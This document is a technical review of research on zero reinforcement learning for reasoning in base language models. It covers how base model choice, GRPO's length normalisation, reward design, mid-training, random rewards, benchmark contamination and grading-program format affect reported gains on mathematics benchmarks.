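With the same zero RL training, a Qwen model often improves steadily while a Llama model of the same size barely improves or falls into repetition. This suggests that zero RL does not produce reasoning ability by itself. Most early attempts to reproduce R1-Zero started from Qwen2.5 models, so it was unclear how much of their success came from the recipe and how much from Qwen's earlier training. Researchers have since applied nearly the same recipe to many base models, and have also modified a base model before RL to see whether the recipe then works better.

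### Ten base models

For SimpleRL-Zoo, Zeng and colleagues applied zero RL to ten base models, six of them from the Qwen family. They used GRPO with eight answers per question and gave a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They took about 8,000 questions from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH. The easy questions came from GSM8K and the lowest of MATH's five difficulty levels, the medium ones from MATH levels 1 to 4, and the hard ones from MATH levels 3 to 5.

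| Base model | Training questions | Average of six mathematics tests, before and after | AIME 2024, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Easy | 5.3% → 18.6% | 0.0% → 0.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Easy | 10.6% → 22.0% | 0.2% → 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | Easy | 11.3% → 29.2% | 0.0% → 0.6% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Hard | 27.6% → 49.6% | 0.5% → 13.1% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Medium | 12.1% → 20.9% | 0.3% → 0.7% |
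| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Hard | 18.5% → 36.1% | 0.1% → 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hard | 40.3% → 55.2% | 0.3% → 15.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Hard | 37.2% → 59.5% | 8.6% → 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Hard | 43.2% → 56.8% | 3.4% → 14.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Hard | 45.9% → 61.9% | 4.5% → 27.2% |

Every model's average improved, but the final scores differed widely. Qwen2.5-1.5B finished well above Llama-3.1-8B, which has about five times as many parameters. Llama's score on AIME did not change. About 9 of the 13.3 points Mistral-7B gained came from the school-level problems in GSM8K.

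The recipe differed slightly across the ten models. The weaker models got easier questions and a simpler prompt, because a more complicated prompt made them write irrelevant text and destabilised training. Part of the improvement comes from learning to answer a question in the expected way. Mistral-Small-24B rose from 31.7% to 78.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and it cannot have learned that much about other subjects from 8,000 mathematics problems.

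The base model may also affect whether reinforcement learning sharpens existing abilities or expands them. On AIME 2024 and AMC23, the trained version of Mistral-Small-24B stayed 13 to 30 points ahead of its base model at every number of attempts up to 128. Yue and colleagues had found that the Llama and Qwen models from the same project lost their lead over their base models within tens or hundreds of attempts. Mistral's base model might still catch up with more than 128 attempts.

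### Matching the questions and rewards to the model

GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers that are all right or all wrong, so which questions are useful depends on what the base model can already do. Before training, Mistral-7B solved 21.2% of GSM8K and 4.2% of MATH500. If all the questions in a test were equally hard for the model, 15% of groups of eight answers would contain no correct answer on GSM8K, and 71% on MATH500. Qwen2.5-7B solved 88.2% of GSM8K before training, so under the same assumption all eight answers would be correct in 37% of groups. The true shares are higher because real questions vary in difficulty.

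The experiments fit this calculation. When Zeng and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on harder questions, its accuracy got worse, and with the hardest set its answers grew much longer without becoming more accurate. Qwen2.5-7B did worse when trained on easier questions, and with the easiest set its answers became shorter.

A strict format reward also hurt training. One experiment gave a reward of −1 to any answer that did not put its result in a box. Llama-3.1-8B often broke this rule at first, so many of its correct solutions received the penalty. Its answers quickly lengthened and training collapsed. Qwen2.5-7B followed the rule from the start, but later in training it still lost accuracy and wrote much shorter chains of thought. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* describes a run with no separate format reward. The grading program looked for the answer only inside the required tags, and the Qwen base models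 soon learned to use them.

The number of answers per question matters too. After 100 steps, Mistral-Small-24B was about 6 points more accurate with 32 answers per question than with eight, while training with four or fewer was unstable. Larger groups are more likely to contain both right and wrong answers. A run on a weak base model may therefore fail because the recipe was tuned for a stronger one.

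### Whether longer answers contain more checking

Answers became longer in nine of the ten SimpleRL-Zoo models. DeepSeek-Math-7B went from about 300 tokens per answer to more than 1,200 within 80 training iterations. The exception was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which can handle only about 4,000 tokens at a time.

To find out what the models' longer answers contained, Zeng and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to look for four behaviours in answers to olympiad problems: verifying a result, backtracking, setting subgoals and working through cases one by one. In Mistral-Small-24B, verification and backtracking rose from almost 0% of answers to about 50%. In Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B, verification and working through cases became three to four times as common. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B often showed these behaviours before training and changed little, although their answers grew longer. The two smallest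 Qwen models mainly learned to set subgoals.

Mistral-7B showed no such growth. Many of its answers reached the length limit in an incoherent mixture of languages. For most of the other models, fewer than 5% of answers hit the limit, so their longer averages came from finished answers.

GPT-4o's labels and a count of reflection markers can disagree. In DeepSeek-Math-7B, words such as "recheck" and "wait" stayed rare throughout training, but GPT-4o labelled checking much more often. Zeng and colleagues read the answers and found that the model was recalculating intermediate results or considering other cases without using such words. Kou and colleagues' count of "wait" can therefore miss some checking. But they also found that automatic judges such as GPT-4o can be wrong.

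### Open-Reasoner-Zero's training curves

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* covers a narrower range of base models, all from the Qwen2.5 family, but its training runs are longer. Reward and answer length rose at all four model sizes, but the final scores depended heavily on size.

| Base model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.0% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.5% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.9% | 81.4% |
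| Qwen2.5-32B | 48.1% | 92.2% |

The advantage of a larger base model also holds at much greater sizes. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applied zero RL to a trillion-parameter base model, which learned more from each training sample than a 104-billion-parameter model and reached higher final performance.

Length and reward did not always move together in the Open-Reasoner-Zero runs. The 32B model's answers fluctuated in length while its reward kept improving. The 7B model had what its developers call "step moments", when test accuracy and answer length both jumped. Near step 680, reward and length began to rise faster at the same time, and the developers noticed more pronounced reflection in the answers afterward.

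An answer counted as reflective if it contained any of five expressions, including "wait", "alternatively" and "however". Throughout training, correct answers with at least one of these expressions were longer than the average answer. This is weak evidence that reflection accounts for the extra length, because a longer text is more likely to contain any given word, and "however" has many other uses.

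The amount of training data also affected the curves. Runs on the 7,500 MATH training questions soon levelled off, while runs on 57,000 questions reached higher rewards and longer answers. A larger question set could therefore change how two base models compare.

### How GRPO's formula can lengthen wrong answers

Some of the growth in answer length may come from the training formula. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces it to GRPO's division by answer length, which weakens the per-token penalty on long wrong answers. If two of the eight answers in a group are correct, each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58, which comes to −0.0058 per token over 100 tokens but only −0.00058 over 1,000. The wrong answers that remain after training therefore tend to be long. Among correct answers, the division favours short ones.

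Liu and colleagues also object to dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes how much each question counts. Their corrected method, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), removes both divisions and also leaves out the KL term:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\tilde A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\tilde A_i\big)\right],$$

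$$\tilde A_i = r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G).$$

In the same group of eight, every token of a wrong answer now gets −0.25, whether the answer has 100 tokens or 1,000. The software can still divide by a fixed number, such as the maximum answer length, because that scales all answers equally.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives very easy and very hard questions more weight than they would otherwise have, but still less than questions the model gets right half the time. In a group of eight answers with one correct, the average size of the advantage is 0.66, compared with 1 in an evenly split group. Without the division, the averages would be 0.22 and 0.5, so the division raises the first group's weight from 44% to 66% of the second's. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to these methods, describes very easy and very hard questions as getting larger advantages than evenly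 split ones. This is true of the one correct answer in the first group, which gets +2.65 while each correct answer in the second gets +1, but it is not true of the average over all eight answers.

To test the correction, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH questions with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Rewards and answer lengths rose together in both runs at first, but when the reward began to level off, only GRPO's answers kept getting longer. On the test questions, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, and its accuracy was about the same. They also compared the methods on a Llama-3.2-3B model with extra mathematical pretraining. With GRPO, accuracy and length both increased, which could look like the emergence of long reasoning. Dr. GRPO kept the accuracy gain and largely prevented the increase in length.

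*RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports the idea that wrong answers cause the growth in output length. It compares two versions of a fine-tuning method, both of which spread training weight over an answer's tokens in the same way. The version that learned from both right and wrong answers produced longer outputs than the one that learned only from right answers.

The bias also occurs outside GRPO. PPO's formula does not divide by answer length, but Liu and colleagues found that five open-source implementations did, including the one behind Open-Reasoner-Zero. The growth in that project's length curves may therefore come partly from its code. SimpleRL-Zoo, however, used a version of GRPO that gives every token in a group the same weight, so dividing by each answer's length cannot explain why nine of its models wrote longer answers.

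Tang and colleagues found what looks like the opposite effect. They left out the division in their first stage to encourage longer answers, but the answers became excessively long, so they restored it to control length. Both findings can be right, because the division shortens correct answers and lengthens wrong ones, and the balance may differ between runs. Answers can also keep growing without the division if long ones are more often correct. When Tang and colleagues restored the division, they also removed the KL penalty and restarted from a base model they had fine-tuned on shortened answers, so their run does not isolate the division's effect.

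### A reward that depends on length

Yeo and colleagues deliberately built a similar preference into the reward. Their cosine reward gives more for a short correct answer than for a long one, and penalises a short wrong answer more than a long one. The aim is to make the model reason efficiently when it can solve a problem and keep trying when it can't. For an answer of length $L$ below the limit $L_{max}$, the reward is

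$$R(L)=r_L+\tfrac{1}{2}(r_0-r_L)\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi L}{L_{max}}\right),$$

where $r_0$ is the reward at length zero and $r_L$ the reward at the limit. Correct and wrong answers have their own values of $r_0$ and $r_L$, and an answer that reaches the limit gets a fixed penalty. Suppose the reward for a correct answer falls from 2 to 1 as length increases, the reward for a wrong one rises from −1 to 0, and the limit is 16,000 tokens. A correct answer then earns 1.85 at 4,000 tokens and 1.15 at 12,000, and a wrong one earns −0.85 and −0.15.

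The cosine reward addressed a problem in models that had already learned long reasoning through SFT. Yeo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, then applied reinforcement learning with a simple reward for correct answers. Both models' chains of thought grew until many exceeded the 16,000-token limit. Accuracy then fell, at some points almost to zero. With the cosine reward, the fine-tuned Llama's answer length and training accuracy were much more stable, and it did better on other tests. These results are evidence about RL after SFT, not about zero RL.

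How the reward changed with length made a large difference. When longer correct answers earned a higher reward, the model's answers grew explosively in length. Even with the intended settings, the model eventually began to repeat itself on hard questions, which reduced the penalty for a wrong answer without bringing it closer to a solution. It also wrote "alternatively" less often, a sign that it was trying fewer approaches. A penalty for repeated phrases made the answers shorter and improved test scores.

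With the same number of training samples, the model did better with a limit of 8,000 tokens than with 4,000 or 16,000. Yeo and colleagues suggest that a model needs more training to learn to use the extra tokens.

### Giving Llama the habits that Qwen already has

Researchers can test the base model's role directly by changing one of its habits and repeating the same training. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues did this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), using Countdown, a number puzzle that requires searching through combinations but little mathematical knowledge. They trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B with PPO for 250 steps under identical settings. Both models started with similarly low scores, but around step 30 Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate. Qwen's final score was about 60%, compared with about 30% for Llama.

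Before reinforcement learning, Qwen already checked results, backtracked from failed attempts, set subgoals and worked backwards from the target much more often than Llama. To see whether these habits caused the difference in performance, Gandhi and colleagues primed Llama before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning it on different sets of 1,000 Countdown solutions. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote each set under instructions to use particular habits. After priming with any set that included backtracking, Llama improved greatly during reinforcement learning and matched or overtook Qwen.

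Two control sets served as placebos. One contained empty chains of thought, and the other filled them with meaningless tokens to match the length of the real ones. After priming with either set, Llama reached only 30% to 35%, about the same as without priming, so having more tokens was not enough. When the researchers primed it only with solutions that ended in a wrong answer, Llama did as well as it had with correct ones. Li and colleagues had similarly found that wrong final answers did little harm in SFT alone.

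After Llama had learned all four habits, reinforcement learning made backtracking and verification more common, but subgoals and working backwards less common. Qwen's way of checking also changed during training. Early on, it wrote remarks such as "8\*35 is 280 which is too high", but later it tried one combination after another without commenting on them.

Priming used Countdown examples, so Llama might have learned something about the puzzle itself. To test this, Gandhi and colleagues took mathematical web pages that contained the habits and had Qwen2.5-32B rewrite them as questions with worked reasoning. As a control, they did the same with pages that contained few of the habits. Each set had 8.3 million tokens. Llama matched Qwen's progress on Countdown after further pretraining on the first set, but improved little after further pretraining on the control set.

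These experiments are strong evidence that the habits caused the difference on Countdown. They do not separate the effects of the four habits equally well, because every priming set with real reasoning included backtracking. The puzzle also suits trial and error, and the models could write no more than 1,024 tokens. Priming is not always necessary either, since in SimpleRL-Zoo, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B came to check their work far more often through zero RL alone.

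Scale is one possible explanation. Each SimpleRL-Zoo batch had 1,024 questions with eight answers each, so a habit that appeared in one answer per thousand would appear about eight times per batch. Gandhi and colleagues used batches of 256 questions with four answers each, so the same habit would appear about once. Their base models were also smaller.

### Changing the base model through mid-training

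In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested a broader change to the base model. They first trained the same pair, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, with GRPO on about 8,000 MATH questions. Qwen's answers grew steadily longer and its accuracy rose. Llama typically gave a boxed answer immediately, then repeated itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit. Its scores barely improved, and on GSM8K they fell.

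The researchers then gave Llama 20 billion tokens of mid-training on different data and repeated the reinforcement learning. MegaMath-Web-Pro, a collection of mathematical web pages, led to large gains. Another collection, FineMath-4plus, led to only small gains, and the model still repeated itself until it reached the length limit. When question-and-answer examples made up a tenth of the data, examples with long chains of thought led to much better results after reinforcement learning, while those with short ones helped only if the mixture also included some general instructions.

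The long examples also made reinforcement learning unstable, with sudden jumps in response length and drops in accuracy. A more detailed prompt made length grow more smoothly, but accuracy still fell late in training. To get steady improvement over 400 steps from the better base model, Wang and colleagues had to change the recipe by raising the length limit in stages, from 2,048 tokens to 4,096 and then 8,192.

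The final OctoThinker models are Llama models trained further on 200 billion tokens, mostly from mathematical web pages, and then on 20 billion more that included short examples, long examples or both. After reinforcement learning, the 3B model trained with long examples performed about as well as Qwen2.5-3B. Many of those examples came from DeepSeek's reasoning models, so part of the improvement amounts to distillation before reinforcement learning.

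A base model's test scores were a poor predictor of how much it would gain from reinforcement learning. Among the 3B models, the version with short examples solved 31.4% of MATH500 before reinforcement learning and the version with long examples solved 25.8%, but the long-example version did slightly better afterwards. Llama scored about the same after 70 billion tokens of mid-training as after 100 billion, but it gained more from reinforcement learning after 100 billion.

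Liu and colleagues found a more extreme case with Llama-3.2-3B, using Dr. GRPO each time.

| Further pretraining | MATH500 before RL | MATH500 after RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4% | 10.0% |
| Mathematical web pages (FineMath) | 18.4% | 38.0% |
| FineMath, then questions joined to their answers | 0.6% | 50.0% |

The model with the lowest starting score, 0.6%, finished with the highest. It had seen many worked answers during further pretraining, so its low starting score probably reflects a poor response to the test's prompt more than a lack of mathematical skill.

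Gandhi and colleagues brought Llama level with Qwen using about 26,000 times fewer tokens than the OctoThinker team, but only on one puzzle. Models may need little text to learn habits such as backtracking, but far more to learn the knowledge that general mathematics also requires. In both cases, the recipe's success depended on what the base model had learned beforehand. Reinforcement learning still mattered, since the improved Llama models gained a great deal from it.

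### What longer answers show

Longer answers can come with more checking, as in Mistral-Small-24B, but answers also grow for reasons that have little to do with reasoning. When Yeo and colleagues ran zero RL on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, answer length fell and then recovered, but never exceeded the base model's. As length recovered, the model's KL divergence from the base model fell. They suspect the KL penalty was pulling the model back towards its old, longer answers.

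A learned reward model may simply give longer answers higher scores. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), a separate team at Tencent, applied zero RL to Qwen3 base models with open-ended tasks such as writing and conversation. The final replies grew longer, but the reasoning before them did not. The team got more reasoning by penalising replies that were much longer than the reasoning and by adding mathematics and science training questions.

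Length bias also does not fully explain the best-known case, R1-Zero. Liu and colleagues compared its answers to 500 MATH questions with those of its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, excluding answers that hit the length limit.

| Average length in characters | DeepSeek-V3-Base | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 621 | 4,965 |
| Wrong answers | 1,039 | 8,206 |

Correct and wrong answers both became about eight times as long. Dividing by length should directly favour shorter correct answers, so on its own it does not predict that correct answers would grow. However, a habit of writing at length could spread from wrong answers to correct ones. It is unclear whether R1-Zero's training had this bias, because the formula in DeepSeek's report does not divide by length.

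R1-Zero's base model already reconsidered its work in some answers, one of which included the words "Wait, I'm overthinking." R1-Zero did this more often. Liu and colleagues drew 100 answers to each question on which R1-Zero sometimes reflected, and for nearly half of these questions, the answers with reflection were no more accurate than those without it. This comparison does not settle whether reflection helps, because a model may reflect more when an attempt is already going badly. A better test would be to remove the reflection from an answer and let the model continue.

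## How much of the measured gain is reasoning

A benchmark score can rise after reinforcement learning for reasons other than better reasoning. A model may recall test questions that leaked into its training data, start writing its answer where the grading program looks for it, or get used to an unfamiliar prompt format, as Liu and colleagues' Llama model probably did.

### Training with random rewards

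Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested how much of a gain depends on rewarding correct answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO several times on the same questions, changing only the reward rule. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The starting model's most common answer | 27.1 points |
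| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Any answer, with a 50% chance | 21.4 points |
| Any answer with a result in a box | 13.8 points |

Random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the rewards of its group, so a correct answer is as likely to be penalised as reinforced, even if the model is usually right. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse, and OLMo 2 improved clearly only with true rewards.

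Part of Qwen's gain came from writing code in more of its answers. Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to MATH-500 contained Python code. The model could not run the code, so it wrote the output it expected. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and answers without it 28.0%. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share with code to 95.6%. If both kinds of answer had stayed as accurate as before, this shift would have added about 10 points, or roughly half of the gain.

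Shao and colleagues also induced Python use without any training, by making every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python". This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15.0 points and lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's by 21.6. However, code doesn't fully explain the gains from training. When they rewarded a particular wrong answer only if the response contained no Python, the gain on MATH-500 was as large as before.

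The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B improved by dropping the same habit of writing code. It had used code in 92% of its answers, but its answers in ordinary language were more accurate (61.5%, against 39.9% with code). Across the rewards that changed this habit, about 94% of the gain came from questions where the model stopped using code. In both models, much of the improvement came from using the better of two existing methods more often, as the selection view predicts.

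### Test questions the model has seen before

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that Qwen2.5 had seen the test questions during pretraining. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, they gave models the first 60% of each question and checked whether the models completed the rest word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
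| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| Minerva | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of MATH-500 questions after seeing only the first 60% of each question, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, which was released after Qwen2.5, Qwen answered 2.0% correctly and Llama 1.0%. This is strong evidence that MATH-500 questions and their solutions were in Qwen's training data.

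To find out whether random rewards work without leaked questions, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems. Each problem combines whole numbers up to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, in up to 20 steps. Many answers are long decimals that a model almost never gets exactly right, so the true reward gives partial credit. For a model's answer $a$ and the correct answer $b$, it is

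$$r = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\min(|a-b|,\,1) - \tfrac{1}{2}\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 8,586, an answer that is off by 0.5 earns about 0.75 and one that is off by 10 earns about 0.5.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on 700 problems and tested on 300 others, separately for five-step and ten-step problems. With true rewards, the model improved steadily and passed the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding errors quickly ruined performance.

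The result fits the memory explanation but does not prove it. Long decimal arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in other ways besides being new, so a habit that helps with one may not help with the other.

Reinforcement learning can also make it harder to detect that a model was trained on test questions. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models (2025)*, researchers deliberately fine-tuned a Qwen2.5-3B model on test questions. A standard detector scored 91.5% at telling which questions the model had seen, where guessing would score 50%. After 280 steps of reinforcement learning, the detector scored close to 50%, while the model's test scores had risen. If a detector finds no contamination in a model that has already had reinforcement learning, that is therefore weak evidence that its training data were clean.

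### Getting used to the prompt template

Developers usually wrap a question in a chat template, a fixed set of markers that separate the user's text from the model's. Wu and colleagues tested the starting models with and without the official template. The template substantially lowered the scores of both Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, because neither base model had learned to use it.

Most of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain on MATH-500 disappeared in this comparison, because reinforcement learning only raised its score with the template to roughly what the base model had scored without one. The instruction-tuned version, which had already been trained with the template, gained very little from the same training. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign of recall, but a model can also reason better when the prompt suits it. The control shows that the base model could already get those scores,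 but not whether it did so by recall or by reasoning.

Even irrelevant text in a prompt can greatly change a model's score. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post accompanying the random-reward experiments, reports that a meaningless prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, almost as much as the gain from random rewards.

### Three explanations for the random-reward gains

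In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in reward programs, Gupta and Joshi (2026) consider it an open question whether these gains come from GRPO's clipping, memorised test questions, or the strength of the starting model.

Shao and colleagues at first left the mechanism open, but their February 2026 revision attributes the gains to clipping. With the usual 20% limit on changes to a token's probability, a token that starts at 0.5 reaches the upper limit at 0.6. Above 0.6, good rewards no longer raise its probability but bad rewards still lower it, so random rewards lower it on average. A token that starts at 0.85 would reach the limit only at 1.02, which is impossible for a probability, so the upper limit never holds back tokens the model already strongly prefers. The lower limit has the opposite effect and helps a token recover if its probability has dropped too far.

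When Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways, random rewards no longer reliably improved the model, although some runs improved by chance. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, used the same model and similar settings, but their runs without clipping often improved and those with clipping sometimes got worse. Random-reward runs vary so much that chance may partly explain both teams' results.

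Chen and colleagues also calculate that the ordinary training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, which affected no more than 0.2% of tokens. These figures are weaker evidence against an effect from clipping than they seem, because clipping's small but consistent bias could build up over many steps, while the effects of random rewards largely cancel out.

Their own explanation is that strong models suffer less from random rewards. Suppose $n_c$ of the $G$ answers in a group are correct. With true rewards, and without dividing by the standard deviation, the advantages of the correct answers add up to

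$$\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G}.$$

Chen and colleagues show that random rewards lose the whole training signal on average. In a group of 16 answers, that loss is 4 if eight are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. A strong model therefore loses less, which helps explain why its training is more stable. But because the average signal left over is zero, the calculation does not explain why the model improves. The loss is also 1.75 when only two answers are correct, so by this measure training a very weak model would be just as stable.

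The experiments better support the strength explanation. Random rewards raised R1-Distill-Llama-8B from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH500 within 100 steps, although base Llama models get worse with them. QwQ-32B also improved when trained on past AIME questions, which are harder, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B did not. These results show that the effect is not limited to Qwen2.5-Math. They do not rule out memory as an explanation, because Chen and colleagues note that the distilled Llama's base model and teacher both show signs of exposure to MATH500.

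In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) give evidence that none of the three explanations is complete. They used newly generated school-level problems and two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. They trained both checkpoints on the same answers with the same random rewards, repeating each combination 16 times.

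| Answers written by | Checkpoint trained | Starting accuracy | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining checkpoint | Pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Pretraining checkpoint | Mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

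The mid-training checkpoint gained more from the same text and rewards, so the number of correct answers in the training batch cannot explain the difference. Leaked questions cannot explain it either, because the problems were new. But the best runs are far above the average, so a researcher who ran only one or two could easily conclude that random rewards do nothing.

In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. When the prompts still included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best run raised a later checkpoint's accuracy from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. The prompts contained no problem to solve, so the model must have become better at using skills it already had. Its mid-training included task-focused data, which may have contained similar mathematics problems.

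### A search for the layers that recall answers

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorised answers inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They compared the base model with a version trained with spurious rewards. They focused on questions that only the trained model got right, and treated these as leaked.

During training with incorrect rewards, the model assigned increasing probability to the MATH-500 answers but decreasing probability to the full text, including the questions. In Llama, both became less probable. Yan and colleagues then copied activations, the numbers a network computes as it reads text, from the trained model into the base model one layer at a time. Copying them from the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, restored many of the correct answers up to layer 20, but the effect fell sharply from layer 21. They conclude that layers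 18 to 20 trigger recall of the answers and that later layers adapt to it.

To test this, they restored the base model's weights in the feed-forward blocks of layers 18 to 20. Accuracy on the supposedly leaked MATH-500 questions fell from 98% to 86%, while accuracy on questions the model could already solve barely changed. Accuracy on LiveMathBench stayed at 70%. This supports the idea that these layers matter more for the newly solved questions than for the others.

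The evidence that the circuit retrieves leaked answers is weaker. The researchers chose these MATH-500 questions because the base model had got them wrong, but it scored 78% on them in this experiment, so it could already answer many of them under slightly different conditions. The study also treats Minerva as a leaked benchmark, but in Wu and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only one of Minerva's 272 questions. A model that kept the trained weights only in layers 18 to 22 scored 46% on Minerva, below the base model's 50%, so these layers do not produce the gain on their own.

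Yan and colleagues also built a check for individual answers. A probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations, estimates at layer 19 whether a question looks leaked. If it does, the program halves the activity of 50 selected neurons. This happened on 79 of 128 newly solved MATH-500 questions, and the model lost 19 of its correct answers. The probe never triggered the change on AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench, so scores there stayed the same. This shows that the probe is selective, but not that the model could still reason normally with these neurons weakened.

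### Answers the grading program can now read

A grading program must find the answer in a model's text before checking it. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measured how much this step affects gains outside mathematics. For one science question, Qwen2.5-7B ended its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s" before reinforcement learning and with a boxed B afterwards. A program that looks only for boxed answers marks the first response wrong and the second right.

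Lyu took models trained by zero RL, mostly from SimpleRL-Zoo, and had them and their base models answer up to 500 questions from each of three multiple-choice tests. Grading programs copied from public code scored the outputs, and then a single new program scored the same outputs again. The new program accepts a clearly stated answer either in a box or in the text. If the public program reports a gain of $g_{rep}$ and the new one a gain of $g_{fix}$, the share due to format is

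$$\frac{g_{rep}-g_{fix}}{g_{rep}}.$$

On the science test ARC-Challenge, for example, Qwen2.5-7B gained 30.6 points when scored with the program that reads only boxed answers, but 9.8 points when scored with the new program. Format therefore accounts for 68% of the 30.6-point gain.

Four pairs of models, all with 7B parameters, had gains clear enough to break down. The average gain was 22.5 points when the public programs scored the responses and 4.0 when the new program did, so 82% of the gain was due to format. That share was 77% when language models replaced the new program as scorer on a sample of 2,720 responses, and 79% when the prompt explicitly asked for a boxed answer. This fits work cited by Lyu in which reinforcement learning mainly strengthened internal features related to formatting.

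The result depends heavily on the grading program. The ARC-Challenge outputs with the 30.6-point gain showed a gain of 1.0 points when graded by a program that also looks for letters in the text, and a loss of 1.8 points when graded by one that looks for a line beginning "Answer:". SimpleRL-Zoo's own evaluation used a script based on the more flexible kind of program, so the 82% does not apply directly to its published scores.

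The conclusion also does not apply to every model. On Qwen2.5-32B trained with DAPO, the format share was 2.1% (95% confidence interval −18.5% to 19.9%). The base model already boxed nearly every answer when asked. Lyu had decided in advance that a share below 40% for this pair would limit the conclusion to models of 7B and smaller.

On MATH-500 and GSM8K, the base and trained models both boxed almost every answer, so there was almost no format gain to measure with programs that read boxes. Automatic checkers can still reject correct mathematical answers. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. Gains also look larger when the base model's reported score is too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared scores in seven reinforcement learning papers with official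 or standardised results and, according to Lyu, found that most of the papers had reported base-model scores below the official ones.

### Other model families and newer tests

The large gains from random rewards mostly do not carry over to newer questions. On AIME 2024, Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 10.2 points with random rewards and 15.3 with true ones. On AIME 2025, which took place after the model's training data were collected, true rewards had a clear advantage. The other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points, on a test where one question is worth 3.3 points.

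Gains from true rewards hold up better. They appear in OLMo 2, on the newly generated arithmetic problems, and in Olmo 3's zero RL model, whose training questions were screened for leaks. The size of the gain depends on the model. On the arithmetic problems, Qwen trained with true rewards beat the best of 16 attempts by its starting model, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not.

Yan and colleagues found the same pattern of memorised questions in Qwen3-8B as in Qwen2.5, but not in Llama-3.1-8B or OLMo-2-7B. The evidence on answer format also comes mainly from Qwen models, since Mistral-7B contributed only two of the 46 comparisons behind the 82% figure.

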